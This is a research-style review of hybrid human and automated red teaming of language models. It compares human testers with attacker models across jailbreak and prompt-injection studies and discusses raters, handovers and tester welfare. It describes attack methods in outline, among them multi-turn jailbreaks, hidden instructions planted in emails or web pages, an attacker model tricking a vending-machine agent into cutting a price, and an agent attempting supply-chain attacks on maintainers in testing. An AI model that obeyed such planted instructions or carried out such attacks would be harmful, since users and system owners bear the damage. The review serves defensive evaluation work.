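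Ten experts completed eight-minute tasks with AdaTest and with CheckList, an earlier testing tool, in random order. They found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest, not counting invalid tests and near-duplicates. Twenty-four people without a technical background found about ten times as many with AdaTest as with a tool in which they wrote every test themselves. But they all used the other tool first, for five minutes, and then AdaTest for ten, so practice may have inflated the difference.

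The non-experts were looking for harmless political statements that a content filter wrongly classified as toxic. The software did most of the writing, but knowing the subject still mattered. Other people confirmed the non-experts' examples about twice as often when the non-experts worked from their own political perspective as when they imagined the other side's.

Rastogi and colleagues later extended AdaTest so that users could ask for tests in ordinary language. Their six practitioners found about 0.8 failures per minute, within the range of 0.6 to 2 in the earlier AdaTest studies. The language model's suggestions produced 80% of the failures in the labelling task and 64% in the question-answering task. The participants wrote more of their own tests in the first half of the session and relied more on the software's prompt templates in the second. They may have been getting better at using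 the tool or becoming more dependent on it.

*Models in the Loop* (Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues, 2021) reports the experiment that best separates different kinds of suggestions. The researchers wanted valid questions about Wikipedia passages that a question-answering model would get wrong. Crowdworkers wrote the questions, some with software that suggested questions they could accept, edit or reject. The researchers randomly assigned workers to conditions and had three other people check each question.

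| Condition | Median time per question | Valid questions the model got wrong | Time per confirmed failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 57 seconds | 0.63% | 3 hours 12 minutes |
| No suggestions, but a bonus for beating the model | 62 seconds | 1.86% | 1 hour 21 minutes |
| Suggestions, most natural first | 38 seconds | 0.62% | 2 hours 25 minutes |
| Suggestions, those the model was least sure about first | 63 seconds | 2.77% | 50 minutes |
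| Suggestions, those the model answered worst first | 56 seconds | 4.02% | 29 minutes |

Natural-sounding suggestions made people about a third faster but no better at finding failures. When the software had already tried the questions on the target model and listed those with the worst answers first, the failure rate rose more than sixfold, although people saved hardly any time per question. Trying the suggestions on the target first was what helped people find failures. AdaTest also does this, while HAAC's software proposes probes that it hasn't tried.

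The suggested questions exposed more failures but were apparently less useful for training a new model, possibly because they were less varied. Bartolo and colleagues also trained new models on the questions and tested them on sets of difficult ones. On one of these sets, a model trained on questions from the last condition in the table scored 26.1, while a model trained on questions from unassisted people who earned a bonus scored 34.2. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because people trying to beat a model also wrote the test questions.

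### From a suggested probe to an inherited conversation

The time savings should carry over to hybrid red teaming, because an automated run also tries its probes on the target model before the expert sees them. The savings might even be larger, because a crowdworker saw a question that the model had answered badly, while an expert also sees the reply and the conversation that led to it. The rater is the weak point, because it often lacks the known correct answers that Bartolo and colleagues' software could use.

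Experts would probably learn less from the examples than the students did. Nearly half of the students had no success in either condition, so even a basic idea could help them. But the practitioners in *PersonaTeaming* did get new ideas from the software, so experienced testers can still benefit.

Anchoring could well be stronger after a takeover. A student who disliked one of HAAC's suggestions could easily edit or ignore it. An expert who takes over at turn 4 has to write a message that fits the previous three turns, including the simulated user's personality and everything the target model has said. The pharmacist who takes over the magnesium conversation will naturally ask about magnesium, and is unlikely to test whether the assistant confuses two medicines with similar names.

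The effect on a group could be even greater. Each HAAC student received suggestions for the products and failures they had chosen, but a team of experts may all start from the same automated run. Each expert might then explore several weaknesses while the team as a whole finds fewer distinct ones. A company could test this by giving some experts a shared run and others separate runs on the same topic, then counting the distinct failures each group finds.

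Experts who take over a conversation could defer to the AI less than the students who submitted unedited reports. The students only had to approve a finished text, whereas an expert has to write the next question and read the reply closely enough to continue. To preserve this close reading, the tool shouldn't draft a report until the expert has written down a conclusion.

Experts may find it harder to avoid deferring to the AI when they choose conversations. HAAC's rater gave its opinion after the student had finished the conversation, so the student could disagree. An expert who skips a conversation in ARES because of its low score never gets that chance. Experts are better placed than students to catch a bad score, but they may accept a plausible one to avoid the work of checking.

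A team could measure this by putting deliberately wrong scores on a few conversations that other experts have already judged. If experts correct most of the wrong scores on the conversations they open, but rarely open those scored too low, the main problem is the order of the list. Placing some low-scored conversations near the top would then help more than asking the experts to be more sceptical.

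## Human and automated testers on the same targets

Whether a takeover is worth the expert's time depends largely on what people find that software misses. Several studies have compared people and software on the same targets. None tested takeover, but they show how people compare with the kind of software they would take over from, and the results have changed quickly since 2024.

### When people were clearly ahead

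In 2024, skilled people easily beat the automated attacks of the time. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) compared experienced red teamers with six automated methods on 240 harmful requests from HarmBench. The targets were versions of a small Llama model with added defences. Up to three people tried each request. Each had 30 minutes and could not see the others' work. Reviewers and GPT-4o then checked the successes.

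Li and colleagues counted a request as a success for the software if any of the six methods worked. Even so, the human success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher on three of the defences. On a fourth, people succeeded with 70.4% of requests. The developers of that defence had reported a 0% success rate for automated attacks, though under different test conditions.

However, the human testers could hold a conversation, while the automated methods worked within a single turn. About 92% of the human successes took more than one turn. Li and colleagues left out a similar automated multi-turn method because its code wasn't available, so the results may reflect the value of conversation as much as the value of human testers.

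One of their findings has held up better. The fourth defence resisted automated attacks better than one of the other three, but people broke it more often than that one. A company that tested only with software could have picked the defence that was weaker against people.

Li and colleagues also tested a model from which developers had tried to remove hazardous biological knowledge. The testers, who weren't biosecurity specialists, found this model much harder to attack. After 240 hours on 43 questions, their success rate was 25.6 percentage points higher than that of the six automated methods combined, but lower than their own rate on any of the HarmBench tests. Li and colleagues suspect that such attacks require experience in the field, which a hybrid tool like ARES is meant to draw on.

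### Thirty challenges on one platform

Automation did better in a later, much larger dataset. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users at 30 challenges on Crucible, a public platform run by Dreadnode. In each challenge, the user has to get past a model's instructions, for example to make it reveal a secret string. Users can type into a chat window or connect their own program.

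Mulla and colleagues inferred from the records whether users had worked manually or used automation, because nobody had asked them. They split each user's attempts into sessions wherever there was a gap of more than five minutes. For the clear cases, they used simple rules. A session counted as automated if it had more than 1,000 requests, or more than 40 within a minute, and as manual if it had 10 or fewer. They used a trained classifier and two language models to help sort the rest. In total, 868 of 19,823 sessions (4.4%) counted as automated.

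They then compared success rates, treating each user's work on one challenge as a single case:

| How the user worked on the challenge | Share of cases solved |
|---|---|
| Manual sessions only | 47.6% |
| Any automated session | 69.5% |
| Automated sessions only (160 cases) | 76.9% |
| Both automated and manual sessions (187 cases) | 63.1% |

Mulla and colleagues call the cases in the last row "hybrid", but these users didn't take over conversations from an attacker model. Many may have tried by hand, failed and then written a program. Someone who solves a challenge by hand in two minutes doesn't need a program, so the hybrid group probably had a larger share of difficult cases. Its lower success rate therefore doesn't show that combining the two methods makes attacks less successful.

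Automation had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 challenges and manual work on the other five. Mulla and colleagues conclude that automation is best for systematic search and that people sometimes do better when a challenge needs creative reasoning. This is plausible, but the results for individual challenges come from too few users to show it. Two very similar challenges both hide the secret in a database behind a chatbot. Manual users did better on one (41% against 25%) and automated users on the other (50% against 0%), but only about four people automated the first and only about four worked purely by hand on the second.

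Successful manual attempts were also faster, taking a median of 1.5 minutes compared with 11.6 for automated ones. Mulla and colleagues point out that this is partly because people don't usually automate a puzzle they can solve in a couple of minutes.

### Who chooses to automate

The users chose their own methods, so the 22-point gap may have little to do with automation. People who can write an attack program probably know more about security than those who can't. Some may have already known what works, perhaps from an earlier challenge, and used a program only to complete the attack. Users who automated may also be more determined. The median user made 18 attempts in total, and 41% of users never solved anything.

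The choice of challenge is a less likely explanation. A rough check using the paper's success rates for each challenge suggests that manual users would have succeeded in about 48% of cases if they had tackled the same mix of challenges as the users who automated. This is almost exactly their actual success rate.

The number of attempts is a bigger problem, because Mulla and colleagues used it to decide which sessions were automated. A user who gives up after five attempts counts as a manual failure, while one who makes 1,500 counts as automated. They report an average of 472.5 attempts per automated session and 8 per manual one. The first figure can't be the average for all 868 automated sessions, because that would mean about 410,000 attempts, nearly twice as many as in the whole dataset. The totals suggest an average closer to 70, still about nine times the manual figure.

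The study is therefore good evidence that people who automate solve more challenges, but much weaker evidence that automating would help a particular expert solve more.

### Minutes against hours

*AIRTBench* (Dawson, Mulla and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 language models on 70 Crucible challenges. The models wrote and ran their own code without human help, and most had ten runs at each challenge. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 43 of the 70 at least once and succeeded in 46.9% of its runs.

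Dawson and colleagues report that the models took minutes on challenges that took people hours or days, and that the models were more than 5,000 times as fast as people on hard challenges. On one easier challenge, people took 41.6 hours on average, while the models that solved it took between 0.4 and 1.4 minutes.

The human times almost certainly include a lot of time when nobody was working. Mulla and colleagues, who used the same platform, measured the time from a user's first attempt to the successful one, including breaks. A person who tried a challenge on Friday evening and solved it on Monday morning would be recorded as taking more than 60 hours. Dawson and colleagues probably used the same measure, because their average for the slowest challenge was 2,440 hours, or more than 100 days. A few long gaps can greatly raise an average but hardly affect a median, and Mulla and colleagues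 report an overall median of only about 22 minutes for users who solved a challenge.

The models' times also omit failed runs, because only a successful run has a solve time. One of the hardest challenges took people almost 1,300 hours on average and three of the models less than 20 minutes, but each of those models solved it in only one run out of ten. The models were probably still much faster than people, but by far less than a factor of 5,000.

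People solved some challenges that no model could, which matters more for hybrid red teaming. All 12 models failed one of these challenges in every run, but 99 of the 444 people who tried it solved it. But the models date from early 2025 or before, and current ones are far more capable.

### Twenty-nine shared scenarios

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) offers a fairer comparison. It covers prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email or a web page, hoping the agent will follow them. More than 500 people took part in a contest with cash prizes. The study also ran an automated search, in which a language model repeatedly rewrote its attacks in response to feedback. The people and the software had 29 scenarios in common.

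At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% of them, with up to 800 tries at each. This comparison favors people, because up to several hundred of them made separate attempts at each scenario and the search ran only once. If three runs of the search each had an independent 69% chance of success, at least one would succeed 97% of the time. The real gain would be smaller, because the search is likely to fail again on a scenario where it has already failed.

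The results for individuals are more relevant to a company that can afford one or two experts. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. They didn't put equal effort into every scenario, so even this comparison is rough. In late 2025, software was about as good as a strong individual at this task, but a large and varied crowd could still find attacks the software missed.

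### Stronger attacker models in 2026

Software has since moved well ahead of human testers at prompt injection. *GPT-Red*, by Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues at OpenAI (July 2026), describes an attacker model trained for red teaming. During training, the model, also called GPT-Red, attacked a range of other models that were learning to resist, so it had to keep finding new approaches. The training took about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for the equivalent stage of its main models.

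To compare GPT-Red with people, Wallace and colleagues took scenarios from a public contest held in late 2025, replaced the human-written attacks with ones written by models, and tried these on GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5, a general model without GPT-Red's special training, did about as well as the people even when it couldn't try out its attacks first. It did better when it could, and GPT-Red did best. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and people in 13%.

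GPT-Red may have had an unfair advantage because it trained against several earlier OpenAI models, which could have included GPT-5.1. That can't explain why GPT-5.5, which had no such training, matched the human testers. Gray Swan's *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals* describes a similar result in ordinary computer security, where an AI agent came second in a test on a university network, ahead of 90% of the human participants. The comparison with red teaming is loose because the target was a computer network, not an AI model.

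People still decided what GPT-Red should attack. The scenarios came from the contest, and Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find new scenarios or whole classes of attack that GPT-Red wouldn't consider. In another test, GPT-Red attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It achieved all three objectives, including cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50, but the researchers had chosen the objectives and given it a simulation to practise on.

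The contest also differs considerably from the work an expert does after a takeover. Each attack was a piece of text placed where an agent would read it, and it succeeded if the agent carried out a specific action. A biologist who takes over a conversation has to judge whether an answer is correct, notice what is odd about it and choose a question that builds on it. GPT-Red has had less training on multi-turn attacks and on getting models to give forbidden information, the two skills that matter most here. The results therefore don't show that an attacker model can replace a biologist over ten turns.

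These results undermine the argument that a human should take over because people are better at wording attacks. A company could bring in people for that reason in 2024, but it is no longer a safe assumption. The case for an expert now depends more on knowing the subject and choosing what to test.

Wallace and colleagues used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, then reran the contest's human attacks on the new model. All of them failed, though the automatic grader wrongly marked one as a success. GPT-Red still succeeded just under 4% of the time. The old human attacks weren't adapted to the new model, so people may still be able to break it. NIST, the US standards agency, favours live contests because participants can respond to the particular model and defence they face.

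### 674 attacks in about three hours

Dreadnode's agent plans and runs attacks from an operator's description, so a person now has to do little of the work. In a case study from *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, the agent tested Meta's Llama Scout model on 68 harmful goals. It ran 674 attacks in about three hours, and the operator wrote no code.

The Dreadnode researchers argue that such a system moves human judgement elsewhere rather than replacing it. People decide what to test, what the results mean and how much risk is acceptable, and they can overrule the rater. If this is right, experts should spend less time in conversations than they would with the hybrid method. The case study can't show this, because nobody tried the same 68 goals by hand or with expert takeover, and the researchers acknowledge that they haven't compared the agent's choices with those of experts. Without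 such comparisons, one run on one model can't rank the two methods or confirm the paper's claim that the agent reduces weeks of work to hours.

The headline success rate of 85% also seems to count 152 refusals as successful attacks. The paper's breakdown lists 401 full successes (59.5%), 20 partial ones and 253 refusals. The 85% appears to come from 573 "findings", of which 152 had low severity. Removing those leaves 421, exactly the number of full and partial successes combined.

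The same Kimi model wrote the attacks and rated the replies. According to Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*, the researchers chose it because models with stricter safeguards often refuse to write attacks on sensitive subjects, including chemical and biological weapons. This suggests another reason to involve an expert in biosecurity testing, who may have to write the difficult questions because the best available attacker model won't.

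### Why the rates are hard to compare

The success rates in these studies vary widely for both people and software, and it would be a mistake to compare them directly to decide which is better at finding failures. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparing attack success rates makes sense only if both rates accurately estimate the same kind of quantity. In their analogy to a medical trial, a higher survival rate two years after taking a new drug than three years after taking the old one would not show that the new drug is better.

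Human and automated testers most often differ in how many attempts they make at each goal. If each independent attempt has a 5% chance of success, a tester who tries each goal once would report success on 5% of goals, and one who tries each goal ten times would report 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, even though their attacks are equally good.

It isn't even possible to convert one rate into the other without knowing how the successes are spread across the goals:

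| How the 5% arises | Success rate with 1 attempt per goal | Success rate with 10 attempts per goal |
|---|---|---|
| Every goal has a 5% chance | 5% | 40% |
| Half the goals have a 10% chance, the rest none | 5% | 33% |
| One goal in 20 always succeeds, the rest never do | 5% | 5% |

Chouldechova and colleagues found that repetition alone can often succeed. They sent each of 160 plain requests, with no attack added, to a Llama 2 model 50 times, and set the model to give highly varied answers. The rater marked at least one reply as a success for 83% of the requests. An earlier study reported 88% for the best of 17 attack methods on the same model, also counting the best of about 50 tries. The two studies used different raters, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the sophisticated attack may have added very little.

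Success rates also depend on whether they are measured per attempt or per challenge. On Crucible, users succeeded in 2% of individual attempts but eventually solved 49% of the challenges they tried. In the prompt injection contest, 28.8% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded without a defence and 43.7% with one, but this does not necessarily mean the defence made the model easier to attack. The contest paid $200 for the shortest successful attack on each challenge, so people had a reason to keep submitting trimmed versions of an attack that already worked, which could have raised the rate.

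Human and automated tests often have different goals, too. Feffer and colleagues found that instructions for human testers tend to be specific to a field, while those for AI agents usually describe harm in general terms. People also mostly test chatbots through an ordinary interface, whereas automated tools send messages directly to a wider range of systems. Some goals are too easy. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten supposedly forbidden requests about politics from the 160 and found that only one clearly broke OpenAI's rules. Seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed, so a model could answer those two without breaking the rules.

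Finally, the rater can favour one side. If the true success rate is α, the rater catches a share T of the real successes and it wrongly flags a share F of the failures, then the expected reported rate is

Tα + F(1 − α).

Suppose that human and automated attacks both succeed half the time, and that the rater is right about 80% of the replies in each case. For the automated attacks, the rater catches 90% of the successes and wrongly flags 30% of the failures, so the measured success rate is 60%. For the human attacks, it catches 76% of the successes and wrongly flags 16% of the failures, so the measured rate is 46%. The software appears to be 14 points better when there is no difference. Something like this could easily happen, because some automated attacks make the target model give muddled replies that commonly used raters mistake for successes.

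A team that uses hybrid red teaming doesn't always need a success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that red teaming can also show that a failure exists, and one clear example is enough to do so. If a pharmacist takes over a conversation and finds that the assistant gives dangerous advice, the pharmacy can fix the problem without knowing whether software would have found it too. The pharmacy needs comparable success rates only when deciding whether to pay for ten more hours of the pharmacist's time or another thousand automated conversations.

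## What red teams do and report in practice

OpenAI wrote in 2024 that it uses manual, automated and mixed methods for red teaming, and its newer safety reports give some idea of how it combines people and software. The reports are good evidence of which tests OpenAI ran, but weaker evidence of how well the tests worked, because OpenAI built the models and chose what to publish. Other developers may use different methods.

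### From people to software

In the 2024 post, OpenAI describes having outside experts test a new model, then deciding whether each problem they find breaks an existing policy or calls for a new one. After checking the quality of the data, the company can turn the examples into automated tests and rerun them on later models. It used this process to prepare its o1 models for release. The post doesn't explain what a mixed method involves.

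OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, describes similar handovers. OpenAI tested Astra with attacker models that adapt to its answers over several turns, derived from "internal red-teaming exercises". It also retested jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) from earlier rounds of testing. Human red teamers supplied some of the difficult requests in other tests. In all these cases, software can repeat material from earlier testing at scale. ARES does the reverse, with software supplying the conversations and a person continuing them.

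In its description of the multi-turn test, OpenAI doesn't say whether people took part in the internal exercises, or whether anyone took over an attacker model's conversation or started a new one. It does report results for different numbers of attempts, and it counts Astra as successful only if Astra gives no unsafe help in any of them. This makes it harder to mistake a larger number of attempts for a better attack.

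Reusing old attacks can make a newer model look safer by comparison, as OpenAI acknowledges. In one set of tests, attacker models wrote prompts designed to beat earlier GPT models, so those models predictably did worse than Astra. Similarly, if the pharmacist found a weakness in the old shopping assistant and the pharmacy used that branch to test a replacement, the replacement could look safer even if it had just as many weaknesses elsewhere. The pharmacy would also need to test the replacement with new conversations.

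For an earlier model, GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests. That is roughly equal to running one Nvidia A100 chip for 80 years. Expert and external testers also looked for gaps. When someone reports a jailbreak, OpenAI reproduces it, works on a fix and tests again. OpenAI doesn't say in its summary whether staff restore the saved conversation or resend the messages from the beginning. These two methods can produce quite different replies.

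OpenAI also plans to expand its use of GPT-Red alongside human and third-party testing, but its July 2026 announcement doesn't describe any handover between them.

### Experts who check but don't take over

*GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a second-hand account by the software security company Socket, describes a 2026 test of Astra's hacking ability. Astra searched for security flaws with the help of up to 64 other agents. Human experts supervised the work and checked the findings, but OpenAI didn't let them suggest ideas or direct the search.

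This rule makes sense if the aim was to learn what Astra could do alone, since a hint from an expert would have spoiled the measurement. Hybrid red teaming records should similarly separate what the attacker model achieves alone from what it achieves with an expert's help, so that any failure following an expert's message in a branch doesn't count towards the model's success rate.

Sometimes other models check whether an attack succeeded. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested three Anthropic models with automated attacks covering 7,826 harmful goals. Five other models judged every apparent success again, and it counted only if at least four agreed. This should remove many false alarms, although the five models could share a mistake. The panel judged only apparent successes, so it couldn't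 recover any that the first check had missed.

### What red teamers say in interviews

Interviews can uncover problems that companies have little reason to publish. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people who did red teaming in China or worked closely with it. They recruited participants through social platforms and referrals from other participants. Participants were 26 years old on average, and more than half had less than a year of red-teaming experience. Interviews with a group like this can show what kinds of problems exist, but not how common they are.

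Eleven of the red teamers had high hopes for automated tools but didn't rely on them. They complained that existing tools were inaccurate, performed badly or didn't suit their work. Automated tools have improved a great deal since then, so the complaints about performance may be out of date, but a capable tool can still be a poor fit for a particular team.

One participant, a university researcher, said that experts must handle the "cold-start" in a new domain, when there are no data or templates to build on. In this view, experts from different fields should write the first examples and principles, which developers can then use to train automated tools.

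Automated tools don't always seem to need an expert's examples to generate probes. ARES can write its first questions from a guidance topic alone, and OpenAI reports that an early version of GPT-Red discovered a new class of attack, with success rates of more than 95% against GPT-5.1. But GPT-Red was working on prompt injection, where software can often check whether the attack caused the intended action. In a new area of biology, someone has to know what a dangerous answer looks like before a rater can score it. An expert's first examples may therefore be more useful for writing the rater's criteria than for generating questions. An expert who begins with an hour of manual testing could supply both the criteria and the questions.

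Better tools won't solve some of the other problems Ren and colleagues heard about. Red teaming often began only after developers had finished the software, when fixing a serious flaw was expensive. One tester's boss hinted that the team should let the defenders win. Another team found a way into a weather system, the defenders couldn't fix the flaw, and managers ordered the testers to stop. A third tester covered only an assigned list of keywords. If managers restrict testing like this, an expert may not be free to follow an unexpected lead, even if the software makes it easy.

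Ren and colleagues suggest that automated tools could help testers get their findings taken seriously. A saved branch might do this by letting a sceptical manager rerun it and see the failure, but only if the manager wanted to look.

### Different instructions for people and agents

The review by Feffer and colleagues shows another difficulty with moving work between software and people. They compared published instructions for human testers and AI agents, and three researchers grouped the differences into themes. The instructions show what organisers told testers to do, which may differ from what the testers did. The review also leaves out instructions that companies kept private.

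People mostly evaluate a reply after the attack, by marking it acceptable or unacceptable or by applying more detailed criteria. Agents often receive a score during the attack and use it to choose the next message. Feffer and colleagues call this difference in timing one of the sharpest structural differences between instructions for people and instructions for agents. Exceptions include contests that give people more points for succeeding in fewer turns.

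When an expert takes over a conversation, the attacker model may already have steered it towards a high score. If the rater rewards long, detailed answers, the conversation may have become more detailed but less accurate, so the expert needs to know what the score measured. Scores affect conversations less directly in ARES, where they influence only later batches of probes.

Handing the conversation from the expert back to the attacker model is harder. An expert might write two messages and then let the model continue, perhaps to try many versions of the same idea. The expert may recognise a good result without being able to define it, but the attacker model needs a goal and the rater needs criteria. If the expert leaves these unchanged, the software may steer the conversation back to its earlier course.

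Other differences could also cause trouble:

| | Common instructions for people | Common instructions for agents | What a handover needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits | Avoid certain actions, such as destroying data | Ignore ethical and legal limits | A check that the expert may continue the conversation |
| Stopping | Finish within a set time, from 30 minutes to two weeks | Stop after a set number of queries or a success | A note of why the attacker model stopped |
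| Role | Write the messages and sometimes judge the replies | Either attack or judge | Someone else to grade the expert's branch |
| Output | Report findings fairly freely | Use a fixed format | A way to record observations that don't fit the format |

The reason a conversation stopped is easy to overlook, but it affects where an expert should continue. If the attacker model reached a query limit (20 in one widely used attack method), the conversation may still be promising, and an expert could reasonably continue from the last message. If the attacker model had been repeating itself for several turns, branching from an earlier message would probably be better.

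### Pair hacking

The closest field example of a takeover comes from a cybersecurity contest. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) describe a 24-hour capture-the-flag event they held at a university, where people solved security puzzles to find hidden pieces of text. They also ran AI agents on the same 17 new puzzles. The best agent solved 12 without help, enough for second place among the human teams.

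The researchers then asked that agent's developers to return to the five unsolved puzzles and try "pair hacking", in which a person watches the agent and intervenes when necessary. Together they solved two more, which raised the score to first place. On one of these puzzles, the agent had wasted its unaided attempt trying to run a program that its system couldn't display. A person helped only by telling it to examine the program without running it, supplying a file that a firewall had blocked, and later prompting it to inspect more of the code.

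This supports the idea that a little expert direction can rescue a stalled attempt, as the pharmacist's did when the attacker model changed the subject in the magnesium conversation. However, the people who intervened had built the agent and knew where it had failed. Tang and colleagues don't report giving the agent another unaided attempt at the five puzzles, so trying again may explain some of the improvement. The two extra puzzles added 800 points, so one was easy (300 points) and the other medium (500). The experiment has no example of people helping the agent solve a hard, 1,000-point puzzle.

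The task also differs from questioning a chatbot. An agent that finds the hidden text has solved the puzzle, but a biologist has to judge whether a chatbot's reply is accurate and dangerous. In pair hacking, the person advises the agent and lets it continue, whereas in a takeover the expert writes the messages. A red-teaming tool could offer both. The pharmacist might tell the attacker model to return to the question about blood pressure tablets, then take over only if the model asked badly.

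Human involvement helped less elsewhere in the contest. Tang and colleagues analysed 2,299 messages from participants who used an AI assistant. Many teams had planned to work with it step by step but handed it whole tasks under time pressure. People with less expertise often gave it poor instructions or kept asking, hoping for the right answer. The best autonomous agents beat most of the human teams. Pair hacking may have worked partly because the people involved knew both the subject and the agent well.

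### Writing harmful prompts and reading harmful replies

Some people support automation because it could spare testers unpleasant work. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of such work in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*. Their 20 participants had links to regional universities in South Korea, whose students and graduates are stereotyped as less able. Participants had 45 minutes to make a chatbot express this stereotype, and they judged 52 of their 82 attempts successful.

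The participants rated their effort 8.4 out of 10 on average. Their distress rose by about 1.1 standard deviations of the individual changes, and their negative feelings by about 1.0. Self-esteem and positive feelings didn't change significantly. The researchers recommended follow-up support for five people because of their reactions. Even so, 14 of the 20 said they would have liked more time, and the work gave participants a sense of agency.

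The questionnaires covered only the time just before and after the task, so they can't show how long the distress lasted. These participants were also testing for insults to their own group, which was probably harder on them than testing for most other failures. On the other hand, the researchers had excluded seven applicants who seemed at higher risk. The results can't predict how a biologist would feel discussing laboratory methods with a chatbot.

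The study also can't separate the effects of writing prompts from those of reading replies, because every participant did both. This matters for hybrid red teaming, which reduces the writing but may increase the reading. Feffer and colleagues warn that people who review automated output are exposed to harmful content much as manual testers are. The researchers themselves read accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm while checking their results.

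In the illustrative ten-hour budget, the hybrid with the better rater cuts the expert's time in conversation to seven and a half hours, so they write less. But they also read eight concerning conversations and find about five serious failures instead of three, so they probably read more harmful material. The tool is meant to find such material, so a more successful version could be harder on its users.

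Automation can also shift the burden of reading harmful content to other people. One participant told Ren and colleagues about long, exhausting sessions labelling such content to train automated labelling tools, and compared the hope that these tools would protect testers to a chicken-and-egg problem. People still have to read harmful content to build the tools, even if the experts who later use them read less of it.

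In biosecurity, the information may be a bigger concern than distress. OpenAI warns that red teaming can produce information that helps people misuse a model, and calls for strict control over access. A tool that saves hundreds of conversations could store much more of this information than a few manual sessions would produce. Its operators should limit who can open the high-scoring conversations, which are the most useful to experts and the most dangerous to leak.

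*When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) draws on other professions to suggest ways of protecting testers. One is de-roling, which means deliberately leaving a role behind after a session. This could suit an expert who has spent an hour writing as a manipulative user invented by an attacker model. The paper also recommends more secure employment and further research on testers' mental health. A hybrid tool could help by letting experts choose their subjects and see a short description before opening a conversation. Nobody appears to have tested whether either measure reduces distress in hybrid red teaming.

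### Keeping testers' skills

*Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Suh and colleagues, 2025) argues that automation should build testers' skills as well as save time, and that testers should keep control over important decisions and adapt their methods to each setting. The argument is based largely on earlier research into content moderation, the work of finding and removing harmful online posts. According to the paper, automation came with pressure on moderators to work faster, and software that wrongly flagged harmless posts could create extra work for them.

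The comparison with moderators is useful because a red-teaming expert also has to deal with a rater's false alarms. But moderators usually decide whether a post can stay online, while an expert who takes over a conversation has to think of the next question. This gives the expert more control and practice than only approving or rejecting the rater's choices.

Hybrid red teaming could still weaken some of testers' skills. Clarke says Faculty didn't design ARES to replace experts, but ARES does take over much of the work of generating probes. A new tester who always starts from promising conversations may never learn how to open one or recognise a line of questioning that leads nowhere. Zhang and colleagues suggest using automation for training, with examples that gradually become more severe, and having software write variations on an expert's prompts. With the second approach, the expert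 would still practise writing probes.

OpenAI expects that people will need more specialised knowledge to judge the answers of more capable models. A team that uses a hybrid tool could therefore hold an occasional manual session on an unfamiliar topic and have other experts grade the results. If testers found fewer failures by hand after months of using the tool, the target model might have improved or the testers might have lost skill. Repeating the session on an older, unchanged model would help to show which.
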